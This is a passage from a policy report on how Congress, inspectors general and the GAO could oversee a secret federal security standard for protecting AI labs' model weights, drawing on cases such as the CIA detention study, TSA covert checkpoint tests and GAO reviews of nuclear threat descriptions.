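Under this division, the members who know most about the attackers would often sit on different committees from those who know most about the companies, so no committee could easily judge whether the standard is adequate. Each could reasonably assume that another was examining it closely. The agency could also give its fullest briefings to the committee that asked the easiest questions.

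Oversight of homeland security has been especially fragmented. The 9/11 Commission found in 2004 that leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security appeared before at least 88 committees and subcommittees, and it urged Congress to create a single point of oversight in each chamber. Some overlap between committees is useful, but much less so if they all rely on the same briefing.

Several Democratic senators have proposed a new congressional committee on AI. John Hickenlooper of Colorado suggested a select committee that would complement the existing ones and give AI constant attention, in a letter released on 19 November (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Ruben Gallego of Arizona had already asked the leaders of both parties for a bipartisan select committee (Senator Gallego's office, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Chris Van Hollen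 of Maryland, who is challenging Schumer to lead the Senate's new Democratic majority, prefers a bipartisan joint committee, with existing committees keeping their oversight role (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

A new AI committee would bring more attention, but creating it would not be enough to give it access to secrets. The Senate faced a similar problem when it created its Intelligence Committee in 1976, and it reserved seats for members of the Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary committees so that people who already oversaw part of the subject would read the same files. An AI committee could likewise reserve seats for members of Intelligence, Armed Services, Commerce and Homeland Security.

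A committee would also have to decide how much of its work to do in public. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that Schumer made a serious mistake in 2023 by conducting much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors. They were criticising off-the-record policy meetings, which need secrecy much less than a description of how a foreign intelligence service steals files. A committee could hear evidence on penalties, inspection and appeals in public and close its doors only for evidence about the expected attack.

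### Powers over agencies and labs

Committees can question officials in closed hearings and require regular reports by law. For example, Congress already receives an annual report on security at nuclear plants. Regular reports are particularly useful for a standard that officials might neglect, because they must account for it by a fixed date even when nothing has gone wrong.

Congress can also attach conditions to money, partly in secret. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill the committee approved in May, lists a public amount of $568 million for one intelligence management account. A classified schedule contains further sums for that account and the amounts for intelligence activities generally. The schedule would go to the appropriations committees and the president, who could not publish it, with a few exceptions. Congress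 could use the same technique to withhold funds from the agency in charge of a lab standard until it revised a weak requirement, and the public might never learn of the dispute.

A single senator can apply pressure by placing a hold on a nominee, which is a threat to object when the leadership tries to schedule a quick vote. In April 2025 Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, placed a hold on President Trump's nominee to lead CISA, demanding that the agency release an unclassified 2022 report on weaknesses in American telephone networks. A hold delays the nomination, but leaders can overcome it by spending floor time. It also works only while the administration wants something from the Senate.

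A committee's use of subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents, depends on who controls the committee. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, said in its *AI Primer for Congress* (2025) that Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, was seeking the power to issue subpoenas alone. It said the chair of the Senate homeland security committee already had that power. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, so their members will chair the committees from January and oversee a Republican administration.

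If a federal official defies a subpoena, the House or Senate can vote to hold the official in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The law that lets the Senate ask a court to enforce its subpoenas mostly excludes federal officials acting in their official capacity. AI companies do not have that protection, so a committee could demand a lab's own records of break-ins and security tests. It could then check the regulator's account against evidence the regulator had not selected.

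A committee that finds a standard too weak can draft a stronger law, but enacting it requires both chambers and usually the president. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

### Rules for revealing a secret

Senate Resolution 400, which created the Intelligence Committee, includes a procedure for publishing classified information. The committee first votes on whether publication would serve the public interest. If the executive branch wants the material to stay secret, the committee notifies the Senate's leaders and the president and waits five days. It may then publish unless the president personally objects in writing and certifies that the danger to the national interest outweighs the public interest in disclosure. If the president does so, the full Senate can decide the matter after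 debating it in closed session. The Senate is not known to have published anything over a president's objection under this procedure.

A House rule sets out a similar procedure, which the House Intelligence Committee used in early 2018, reportedly for the first time. The committee's Republican majority voted to publish a memo criticising the FBI's surveillance of a former adviser to the Trump campaign. President Trump did not object, and the memo appeared on 2 February. The committee then voted unanimously to publish a reply by its Democratic members. Trump declined to release it as written, and a redacted version came out on 24 February. The procedure was slower for the memo the president disliked, and it would probably also be slow for a finding that the administration's own lab standard was weak.

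A member can also disclose a secret without the committee. Under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, nobody may question members "in any other Place" about what they say in Congress, so prosecutors cannot charge a senator for reading a secret aloud on the Senate floor. In the best-known example, Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting in June 1971 and placed thousands of pages in its record. The Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that the clause protected Gravel and his aide for the meeting but did not cover their arrangement with a private publisher.

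The clause does not protect members from punishment by their colleagues. The Senate can censure a member who reveals a secret, remove them from a committee or expel them by a two-thirds vote. Agencies may also share less with a committee they consider careless. Members have seldom used the clause to reveal classified material, and a speech describing a weak lab standard would be as dangerous as a leak.

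### The warnings of Wyden and Udall

As members of the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2011, Wyden and Mark Udall, a Colorado Democrat, knew that the government had secretly interpreted section 215 of the Patriot Act to allow the phone-records programme that Snowden exposed two years later. On 26 May, as the Senate debated extending the section, Wyden warned that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they learned of this interpretation. Udall gave a similar warning, but neither could tell the public that they were talking about phone records.

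The two senators proposed an amendment against secret reinterpretations of public laws, but withdrew it after the committee's chair promised to examine the issue. The Senate approved the extension that day by 72 votes to 23. Many House members knew even less about the programme than senators did. Early that year, the Justice Department had sent both intelligence committees a classified description of the programme and proposed letting all members of Congress read it. The Senate committee made the document available to other senators. The House committee offered briefings but did not circulate the document, and some of the representatives who voted on the extension had joined Congress only that January.

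In March 2013 Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and then "not wittingly". Wyden had sent him the question the day before and knew the answer was wrong, but could not correct it publicly without revealing the programme. Newspapers began publishing Snowden's documents in June. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorised the bulk collection, and the following month Congress passed a law to end it.

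Wyden and Udall had good access and used it diligently. Their warnings were informative, because they would hardly have spoken that way about an interpretation they found ordinary. But listeners could not tell which power they meant or how serious the problem was. Most senators could have read the classified description, yet they voted for the extension. It took a leak to create the public pressure for change. This supports Sagar's view that Congress depends heavily on leaks, although the senators' warnings made it harder for officials to claim later that nobody had objected.

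A similar warning about a lab standard would be riskier. If a senator announced that the public would be shocked by how little the standard requires, foreign intelligence services would also hear it. The senator could reduce that risk by publicly criticising the process instead, for instance by revealing that the regulator had rejected the committee's advice or missed a deadline for revising the standard.

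### The Senate study of CIA detention

The Intelligence Committee's investigation of the CIA's detention and interrogation programme went further, because its staff read the agency's records. The committee began the full study in March 2009, after a preliminary review prompted by news that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. Staff went through more than six million pages on computers in a CIA-leased building in Virginia. Most Republicans on the committee withdrew their staff from the study later that year.

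The committee approved a report of more than 6,000 pages in December 2012 by 9 votes to 6, and the CIA sent a critical response six months later. Committee staff had found an internal CIA review that appeared to support some of their findings. CIA employees searched computer drives reserved for the staff to find out how the staff had obtained the review. In March 2014 the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, accused the CIA on the Senate floor of interfering with oversight. The agency's inspector general later found that five employees had improperly accessed the drives, and the CIA's director apologised to the committee's leaders.

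In April 2014 the committee voted 11 to 3 to send the summary and findings to the executive branch for declassification. Months of argument over redactions followed, partly about whether pseudonyms for CIA officers could remain. On 9 December the committee released a redacted version of about 525 pages. The full study, by then more than 6,700 pages long, remained classified. Udall, who had lost his seat in November, had considered using the Speech or Debate Clause to release the report. On 10 December he described parts of the still-secret CIA review on the Senate floor.

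The study's main finding about oversight was that the CIA had given Congress, the White House and the Justice Department inaccurate information about the programme's operation and results. The agency disputed much of this. It had briefed only the committee's leaders until September 2006, when it briefed the other members on the day President Bush publicly acknowledged the programme. The committee could not have learned from those briefings what its staff later found in cables and emails. Overseers of a security standard for AI labs would likewise need to read inspection reports and the logs of mock attacks, since a regulator might omit failures from its briefings.

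The findings came too late to stop the programme, which President Obama had ended in January 2009, before the full study began. They did inform the public, and in 2015 Congress limited all agencies to interrogation methods in the Army's field manual. But the summary was published more than five years after the study began, and AI labs might replace several generations of models and security systems in that time. The CIA also helped decide what the public could read about its own conduct.

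### The August 2026 letter on AI

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration in August 2026 about its control of AI models. One was Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee (Senator Warner's office, 2026). Kirsten Gillibrand, who led the letter, sits on both the Intelligence and Armed Services committees, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), a release from her office. Despite these positions, the senators had to ask by letter which agencies and officials were making the decisions.

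The letter, dated 3 August and published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), contains nine requests. Besides the points on standards, authority and appeals described earlier, the senators asked how the administration would distinguish an isolated jailbreak (a trick that defeats a model's safeguards) from a danger serious enough to justify restrictions. They also asked about changes to models that officials had informally requested from companies, and how the government kept records of those requests. They argued that the executive must keep Congress fully informed when it uses a power that Congress delegated, such as export control.

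The request for an unclassified response with a classified annex was sensible because it would have let the senators discuss the main answer openly while their committees examined sensitive evidence. But none of the nine requests covered how well labs protect their weights, so even a complete answer might have revealed little about the labs' security.

The 30-day deadline passed in early September, and no public reply has appeared. The administration could have replied privately or in classified form without outsiders knowing. On 9 September, advocacy groups urged Trump to release the testing framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Later that month Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, asked the White House for more AI oversight, warning of attacks on hospitals and electric grids (Gold, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*, 2026). In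 October two Democratic senators asked how much industry had influenced the framework, which was still secret (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026).

A letter from individual senators has no legal force. A committee could ask the same questions and follow them with a subpoena or a condition on funding, but Republicans controlled the committees when the five senators wrote their letter.

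### Two bills that would require notice to Congress

Two bills from June 2026 would give Congress information about attacks on labs without waiting for officials to volunteer it. One is S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Gillibrand introduced. It would apply to companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon. They would have 72 hours after discovery to report a theft of model weights, a foreign adversary's attempt to gain access, a supply-chain compromise or tampering with training data. They would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour. The duty appears to cover models that a supplier develops for other purposes, so it could reach further than the contract standards in section 1513 of the 2026 defence act.

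The Secretary of Defense would then have seven days to notify the House and Senate Armed Services committees, and no others. A company's report must specify whether anyone accessed or copied the weights. The notice to Congress must include the suspected means of compromise and the effects on the department, but it need not directly state whether anyone accessed or copied the weights. The bill requires later updates to the committees but no public notice or annual public count of incidents.

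The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would cover any developer whose models the Commerce Secretary considers a significant risk to national security or public safety. Developers would have up to seven days to report stolen weights, credible attempts to steal them and several kinds of dangerous model behaviour. They would also have to report near misses in which luck, rather than their own safeguards, prevented serious harm. Reports of near misses would be especially valuable to an overseer because they can expose a weak standard before it leads to serious harm. The Secretary could impose civil penalties of up to $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately.

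Moran's bill would send notice of incidents to ten members of Congress: the party leaders of both chambers, the chairs of both intelligence committees and the chairs of four committees on commerce, science and energy. They would receive it within 48 hours for an imminent or continuing danger and within 30 days for other incidents. The list omits the chairs of the Armed Services and Homeland Security committees. It also omits the senior minority members of all committees, so the minority would depend on its two leaders to pass the information on.

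The reports would be exempt from public disclosure, and no government could use them to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. These protections encourage companies to report honestly. Officials could still use a report to prevent a risk to national security, but a company might argue that a stricter security requirement was regulation and therefore barred. Congress would need to resolve this before combining the bill with a binding lab standard.

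Neither bill requires a developer to say whether it was meeting a security standard when the incident happened. That detail would help an overseer tell a weak standard from poor compliance.

The executive branch has started to build its own reporting system. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) reports that a White House task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, in charge of designing the process. Gillibrand's bill would send contractors' reports to whoever holds that post, but would also legally require that Congress be informed. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it enacts them first. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) listed Moran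 as his bill's only sponsor in July.

### How committees perform on the five tests

| Test | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Strong for the intelligence committees, uneven elsewhere | Agencies often control what they share, and a lab standard may fall outside existing duties to inform |
| Independence | Moderate | The regulator cannot dismiss members, but party loyalty can weaken their scrutiny of a president |
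| Competence | Weak to moderate | Few members or cleared aides can test a lab's defences themselves |
| Power | Strong but slow | Congress can change the law or the budget, but a single committee cannot order a new standard |
| Informing the public | Weak | Members may warn in general terms, and the president can delay or obstruct a fuller account |

Committees can improve their competence by asking the GAO for a review or by hiring engineers with clearances. Congress once had its own technical adviser, the Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding it in 1995.

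Informing the public is harder, though a recorded vote would help. Congress could require the responsible committee to vote every year on whether the lab standard is adequate and to publish the count. If a unanimous committee became sharply divided the next year, the public would know to ask why, and thieves would learn little about any particular defence. Party loyalty could distort these votes, as the narrow approval of the detention study suggests, so votes against the standard by members of the president's own party would be the most informative.

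## Can inspectors general check the agency that runs a secret standard?

An inspector general is an investigator who works inside a federal agency and reports both to its head and to Congress. Congressional committees depend heavily on what agencies tell them, but an inspector general's staff can read the agency's files, interview its employees and try to get past its defences. If a regulator of AI labs quietly stopped inspecting them, its inspector general would be well placed to notice.

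### Powers and limits

Congress set up most of these offices under the Inspector General Act of 1978. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counted 70 offices in July. The president appoints the inspectors general of cabinet departments and other large agencies, with Senate confirmation, while the heads of most smaller agencies choose their own. Inspectors general hire their own staff and largely decide what to audit, but Congress can also order a review.

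Inspectors general have a right to their agency's records and can subpoena documents from private companies. Most cannot force a company's employees to testify, but the Pentagon's inspector general can. After an audit, they can only make recommendations, and the agency must reply but may disagree. If a problem is especially serious, the inspector general can send the agency's head a "seven-day letter", which the head must forward to Congress within a week.

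Most agency heads cannot stop an inspector general's audit. GAO's *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities* (2009) listed seven exceptions: the Departments of Defense, the Treasury, Homeland Security and Justice, the Postal Service, the Federal Reserve Board and the CIA. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Energy now has a narrower power to deny that department's inspector general access to certain nuclear secrets and intelligence.

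The Secretary of Defense can stop audits that need information about intelligence, counterintelligence or sensitive operational plans, according to the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General*. The U.S. Code's *Special provisions concerning the Department of Homeland Security* gives the Secretary of Homeland Security a similar power. An audit of a secret standard for AI labs would need intelligence about foreign hackers, so either secretary could probably stop one in their own department.

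A Homeland Security secretary who blocks an inspector general's work must give the inspector general written reasons within seven days. The inspector general then has 30 days to send those reasons to Congress and say whether they are sound. These requirements make the power awkward to use. GAO found that by 2009 only one of the seven agencies had ever used it. In January 1998 the Attorney General delayed a Justice Department report on allegations about the CIA, Nicaraguan rebels and crack cocaine because of a continuing drug investigation. The inspector general published the report unchanged six months later.

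### Obstruction without a formal halt

An agency can obstruct an audit without formally halting it. Joseph Cuffari, the Homeland Security inspector general, wrote to congressional committees on 2 March 2026 that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office. Senator Gary Peters (2026) attached the letter to one of his own. Although Cuffari had never received a written notice halting an audit, he listed 11 cases in which the department had refused or withdrawn access to information. In two of them, other intelligence agencies had already approved his office's access to a tightly restricted programme, but Homeland Security's intelligence office would not give the final briefing required for entry.

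The department's general counsel had asked Cuffari's office to justify its requests more fully and suggested the office was on "fishing expeditions". Cuffari replied that the counsel had cited no law allowing a refusal. Kristi Noem, then the secretary, had also asked for a list of all his pending work so she could consider ending some of it. Senator Tammy Duckworth of Illinois said the general counsel's unprompted reminders about the power to halt audits were an implied threat, according to a news report on her website (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, 2026).

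A formal halt would have led to a notice to Congress. Committees learned of the informal refusals because Cuffari complained, and he noted that the law requiring him to report them had technically lapsed. A law on AI labs could make that reporting duty permanent.

### Who would audit a standard for AI labs

The answer depends on which agency runs the standard.

| Agency in charge | Inspector general | Could the agency's leadership stop an audit? |
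|---|---|---|
| NSA | The NSA's own, and the Pentagon's | The Secretary of Defense could stop one by the Pentagon's inspector general |
| Department of War | The Pentagon's | Yes, with notice to Congress |
| Commerce Department | Commerce's | No special power |
| Homeland Security, which includes CISA | Homeland Security's | Yes, with notice to Congress |
| Treasury | The Treasury's | Yes, with notice to Congress |

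Commerce looks like the best choice for independence, but its inspector general has a right only to records available to Commerce. Those would include the standard and the inspection reports, but perhaps not the NSA's intelligence about attackers. The NSA's inspector general would have the opposite problem. If several agencies shared the work, oversight could be as fragmented among inspectors general as it is among congressional committees.

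Congress could avoid this by naming a lead inspector general and giving that office access to every agency's records on the standard. The Federal Reserve's inspector general already covers the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as well, and for long military operations overseas, the U.S. Code requires the chair of the council of inspectors general to designate a lead.

None of these officials has a general right to enter a private lab. They could subpoena a lab's records and read the regulator's files, and they could join an inspection if the company agreed or a new law required it. Surprise tests would be harder than at airports, where auditors can queue at a public checkpoint, because an auditor who broke into a company's network without permission might be committing a crime.

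### Covert tests of airport checkpoints

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, screens airline passengers under partly secret procedures. In 2015 the department's inspector general, John Roth, sent auditors through checkpoints with concealed test items to see whether the body scanners, their software and the screeners would find them.

On 1 June, before Roth's office had finished its report, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests. In one test, an auditor set off an alarm, and the screener who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back. Government officials confirmed the figures to CNN, according to WTVR's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015). Seventy tests is a small sample, but a standard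 statistical calculation puts the underlying failure rate for such tests between about 88 and 99 percent.

In his September testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*, Roth (2015) said that the testers were auditors "without any special knowledge or training". They ran multiple tests at each of eight airports of different sizes, some with private screeners, and the results were consistent across all of them. The failures involved technology, procedures and human error, and the auditors found "layers of security simply missing".

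Roth told a House subcommittee that TSA's own covert tests had already produced similar results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. An outside tester was still valuable because TSA could not choose the methods or keep the results from Congress. However, such tests depend on surprise. In a 2009 report covered by Defense Daily, the inspector general's office found that a message on a TSA network had described covert testers and their methods. A senior TSA official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes but never told the inspector general.

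Within a day of receiving the preliminary 2015 results, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson summoned TSA's leaders and ordered a plan to correct the problems. He reassigned the agency's acting head on the day the leak was reported, and publicly announced retraining for screeners, revised procedures and new tests of the scanners. Roth said the findings had led to significant changes in leadership, operations, training and policy, but he could not describe most of them in public. Some changes preceded the leak, so the audit evidently had an effect apart from the publicity.

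After another round of tests in 2017, the office again found vulnerabilities in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures, and made eight recommendations. ABC News reported a failure rate of roughly 80 percent, citing an unnamed source. The public can't tell whether the drop from 96 percent reflects better screening or different tests. TSA accepted the findings and promised to act on the recommendations "aggressively", according to ABC News. GAO later found that TSA had sometimes taken up to seven months just to assign an office to fix a weakness that covert tests had exposed.

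### The summary and the leak

The public version of the 2015 audit, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Covert Testing of the Transpiration [sic] Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015), explained in four short paragraphs what the scanners do and what the office had set out to test. The office reported that it had made one recommendation but withheld the number of tests, the names of the airports and the results, so a reader could not tell whether screeners had missed three items or 67. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) was even shorter, but it did state that the auditors had found vulnerabilities.

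The public therefore learned far more about the scale of the failure from the leak. But the leaked account was misleading about the tests. Fishel and colleagues described "Red Teams" working at dozens of airports, and quoted a former TSA chief who had called the agency's own testers "super terrorists" with inside knowledge of its protocols. Readers might reasonably have concluded that hardly any real attacker could do as well. Roth testified that ordinary auditors had beaten the checkpoints, which removed that excuse. The leak also revealed to attackers that a pat-down had missed a device on a man's back, a detail the public did not need to judge TSA.

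Roth's testimony comes closest to what a public account of a secret standard should contain. He described who did the testing, how widely they tested and how bad the results were, without naming a method that got past screening. He thought TSA was justified in classifying the results, and any analysis or comparison of them, at the secret level. But that let the agency under audit decide how much of the audit the public could read. A year earlier, his office had made public a comparison that told taxpayers a good deal but gave little help to a bomber. It said that checked-baggage screening had not improved since 2009 despite more than $550 million of investment.

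The office can also be direct about less sensitive subjects. In October 2026 it published a summary of an audit that found TSA was not properly safeguarding facial recognition data (Cope and Ladun, 2026, *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial*).

### The dispute over shoes

Recent covert tests at checkpoints raised a question about the standard itself. On 8 July 2025 Noem began letting passengers keep their shoes on. The tests reportedly found that some body scanners could not scan shoes, so a screener could follow the new procedure perfectly and still miss a bomb. On 26 August Cuffari sent Noem a seven-day letter about a significant finding, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem's Reckless 'Shoes On' Airport Screening Policy*.

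On 18 September the department restricted a key finding, now classified top secret, to 13 people. They were three members of Congress, two of Cuffari's staff, seven department employees and one White House official, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. TSA's leaders, who would have to fix the problem, were not on the list. Cuffari could not discuss the substance of the finding with them or with most of Congress.

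Cuffari's office issued its final report in November. The department owed a formal reply by 30 January 2026 but had not sent one by late March. Noem had testified that the department had carried out all the recommendations, but Cuffari wrote that he had received no evidence of this. TSA's acting head, Ha Nguyen McNeill, testified that she had read the final report in November and agreed with it, according to Duckworth. She may have seen a version without the restricted finding. IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning* reports that the claims are disputed.

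The policy stayed in place after Noem left. Her successor, Markwayne Mullin, told Representative Eli Crane at a House hearing in November 2026 that it had never put travellers at risk (Price, 2026, *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing 'very concerning'*). Cuffari's office had tested a secret security system, apparently found that a new rule had weakened it, and warned Noem, but it could not make her change the rule. Much of what the public knows comes from letters and internal messages that reached journalists.

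### Audits of regulators

TSA runs most checkpoints itself, but a regulator of AI labs would oversee private organisations, as TSA does when it requires airports to vet their workers. Insider access would matter just as much at a lab as at an airport. Roth reported in 2015 that TSA inspectors at larger airports might review as few as one percent of workers' applications, often from photocopies that could hide a forgery. In November 2026 the inspector general's office found that TSA had failed to enforce its own vetting rules at about 20 airports (Newhouse, 2026, *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*). Some workers kept active badges for months despite security notices that should have disqualified them.

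The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general examined a closer parallel, cybersecurity inspections at power plants, in a June 2019 audit. The office concluded that the inspections gave reasonable assurance that operators were protecting their computer systems, but warned that the Commission could run short of inspectors with the right skills as staff retired. Because inspectors had concentrated on whether operators had carried out their security plans, the office also recommended measuring how well the plants' defences performed.

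The office could publish these findings because they concerned staffing and methods of inspection. They are useful evidence about compliance, but the auditors did not assess whether the cyberattack in the Commission's design basis threat was strong enough. An inspector general would need to hire or borrow penetration testers to answer that question for AI labs.

### How an insider can report a weak standard

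Audits take months, and an employee may already know that a standard is failing. A cleared employee can lawfully tell the agency's inspector general, using a secure system for any classified detail. Under the U.S. Code, employees of the NSA and its contractors who want to tell Congress about an "urgent concern" may also report it in writing to the Pentagon's inspector general or to the inspector general for the intelligence agencies as a whole. In 2024, Congress removed a step from this procedure in which the inspector general had to decide whether the complaint was credible.

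An urgent concern includes a serious problem or breach of law in an intelligence activity, but not a difference of opinion about public policy. An official who discovered that the regulator had hidden failed inspections would have a strong case on the substance, but a complaint that the standard assumed too weak an attacker might count as a policy disagreement. Regulating private labs might also not count as an intelligence activity. Congress could solve both problems by stating that officials may report an evidence-based belief that the standard would not stop the expected attackers.

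Federal rules forbid agencies to revoke intelligence employees' clearances or otherwise punish them for lawful reports. Separate laws protect many employees of federal contractors. An AI lab's staff may have neither protection if the lab has no relevant government contract. A California law in force since January 2026 protects some AI employees who report catastrophic dangers, but it would not always cover reports that model weights are poorly protected. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would be more useful here because it would protect AI workers who report security lapses that could let someone steal the technology.

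Lab employees would also have trouble recognizing violations if they could not read the standard. An engineer might see that administrators share a password but not know whether the standard forbids it. The engineer should be able to report this to a cleared official, who can check it against the standard.

The official must also investigate independently. In March 2007 a former security manager wrote to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that guards were sleeping on duty at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The Commission referred the complaint to the plant's operator, which reported no evidence to support it. A guard then filmed his sleeping colleagues, and a New York television station broadcast the video that September.

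### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days after taking office, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email. They included Robert Storch at the Pentagon, who would have been responsible for auditing any lab standard the department ran. A 2022 law required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons, and Trump gave neither. *Trump's Illegal Firing of Inspectors General*, a page by American Oversight, a group that litigates for government records, called the dismissals illegal and "an alarming show of contempt for independent oversight".

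Eight of the dismissed officials sued. On 24 September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that Trump had broken the law but declined to reinstate them. She reasoned that he could give the required notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. The law therefore delays a removal and requires the president to explain it, but does not stop a president who is determined to replace an inspector general.

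Inspectors general still work across the government in late 2026, and the notice requirement is still law. The courts are still deciding how far the president's power to dismiss officials goes. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* reported in August that an appeals court would consider the dismissal of two immigration judges. A ruling for the president would not directly settle the legal position of inspectors general, but it could make them more cautious.

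Inspectors general also face financial pressure. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld funds from the council that coordinates them, and more than a dozen of their websites went offline for a time.

Cuffari kept his post in January 2025 and still accused the department of obstruction a year later. Inspectors general can act independently without secure jobs, but doing so takes some courage, which Congress cannot rely on every appointee to have.

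### Inspectors general on the five tests

| Test | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Strong in law, uneven in practice | They may read nearly all of an agency's records, but some secretaries can stop an audit and officials can stall one |
| Independence | Moderate | They report to Congress and choose their own staff, but the president can dismiss many of them |
| Competence | Good on compliance, weaker on adequacy | Auditors can test a checkpoint or check inspection files, but few can judge defences against a foreign intelligence service |
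| Power | Weak | They can only recommend changes |
| Informing the public | Weak to moderate | The agency under audit often controls classification, though testimony can reveal a good deal |

Congress could improve the last two ratings without publishing any technical finding. It could require the agency to announce, 90 days after each classified audit, whether it has accepted the recommendations and how many it has not yet carried out. Under this rule, travellers would have known by the end of January 2026 that Homeland Security had not answered its inspector general.

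## What has the GAO found when it examined secret standards?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, not the executive branch, so no agency head can halt its audits as some can halt an inspector general's. Between 2004 and 2007, it examined the secret threat descriptions on which security at American nuclear sites was based. It followed one description from draft to final version, compared it with another agency's, and published its conclusions without revealing the number of attackers or the weapons in either description.

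### From request to report

Most GAO reviews begin when a congressional committee or subcommittee requests one, or a law or committee report requires one, according to GAO's *Acting U.S. Comptroller General*. Auditors agree on the questions with the requester, read the agency's files, interview its staff and send the agency a draft. GAO prints the agency's formal reply in the final report and later records on its website whether the agency has acted on each recommendation.

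When the evidence is secret, GAO often writes a classified report and a public version, which the agency that owns the secrets checks before release. In early 2006 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told GAO that a draft public report on power plants still contained Safeguards Information, the restricted category that covers plant security. GAO removed the details, but NRC could not make it remove its criticism of the Commission. GAO describes the published version, *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), as substantially the same as the classified one, which has more detail about the design basis threat (DBT) and the plants' defences.

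### What GAO may read

Federal law requires agencies to give GAO the records it needs for its audits. If an agency refuses, the comptroller general, who heads GAO, can send a formal demand, report the refusal to Congress and eventually sue. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed GAO's suit for records of an energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney, and GAO did not appeal. In 2017 Congress restated GAO's right to sue.

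However, GAO cannot sue for records about activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Under Intelligence Community Directive 114, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2011 after Congress demanded written rules, intelligence agencies should generally cooperate with GAO. But they usually withhold information from reviews of core intelligence work, including collection, analysis, counterintelligence operations and funding.

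GAO encountered a mild form of this problem in its 2006 review. The Commission had blacked out other agencies' classified information in its files. GAO chose the passages it wanted to read, the Commission asked the agencies for permission to share them, and all but one agreed.

If the Commerce Department ran a security standard for AI labs, GAO would have much the same gap in access as the department's inspector general. GAO could demand the standard and the inspection reports, but the National Security Agency (NSA) could probably withhold its estimates of foreign hackers' abilities by treating them as intelligence analysis. Congress could reduce this problem by giving GAO an explicit right to see the threat assessments behind the standard.

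GAO has no general right to enter private companies or read their files. It can examine a contractor's records if they relate directly to certain federal contracts, and it can subpoena private records only where a law or agreement already gives it access. Nuclear operators are used to federal inspectors, and GAO's auditors toured several plants and interviewed their guards. An AI lab without a federal contract could turn the auditors away unless Congress gave them a right of entry. The FRONTIER Act, a bill on the developers of the most capable models, would give GAO a role in AI oversight.

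### An unsettled leadership

The comptroller general serves a single 15-year term. The president cannot dismiss the comptroller general, and Congress can do so only by impeachment or by a joint resolution for specific causes, so the job is much more secure than an inspector general's. Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown has been acting comptroller general since then.

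Under a 1980 law, ten congressional leaders from both parties form a commission that recommends at least three candidates to head the GAO. The president nominates one for the Senate to confirm. *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026) reports that Republican leaders skipped the commission in November 2026. When Democrats complained, Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee that handles the nomination, replied that the two parties had submitted separate lists the last time. In the past, though, the commission had at least met and interviewed candidates. David Walker, a former comptroller general, warned that bypassing it would "undercut the credibility of the person and the effectiveness of the GAO".

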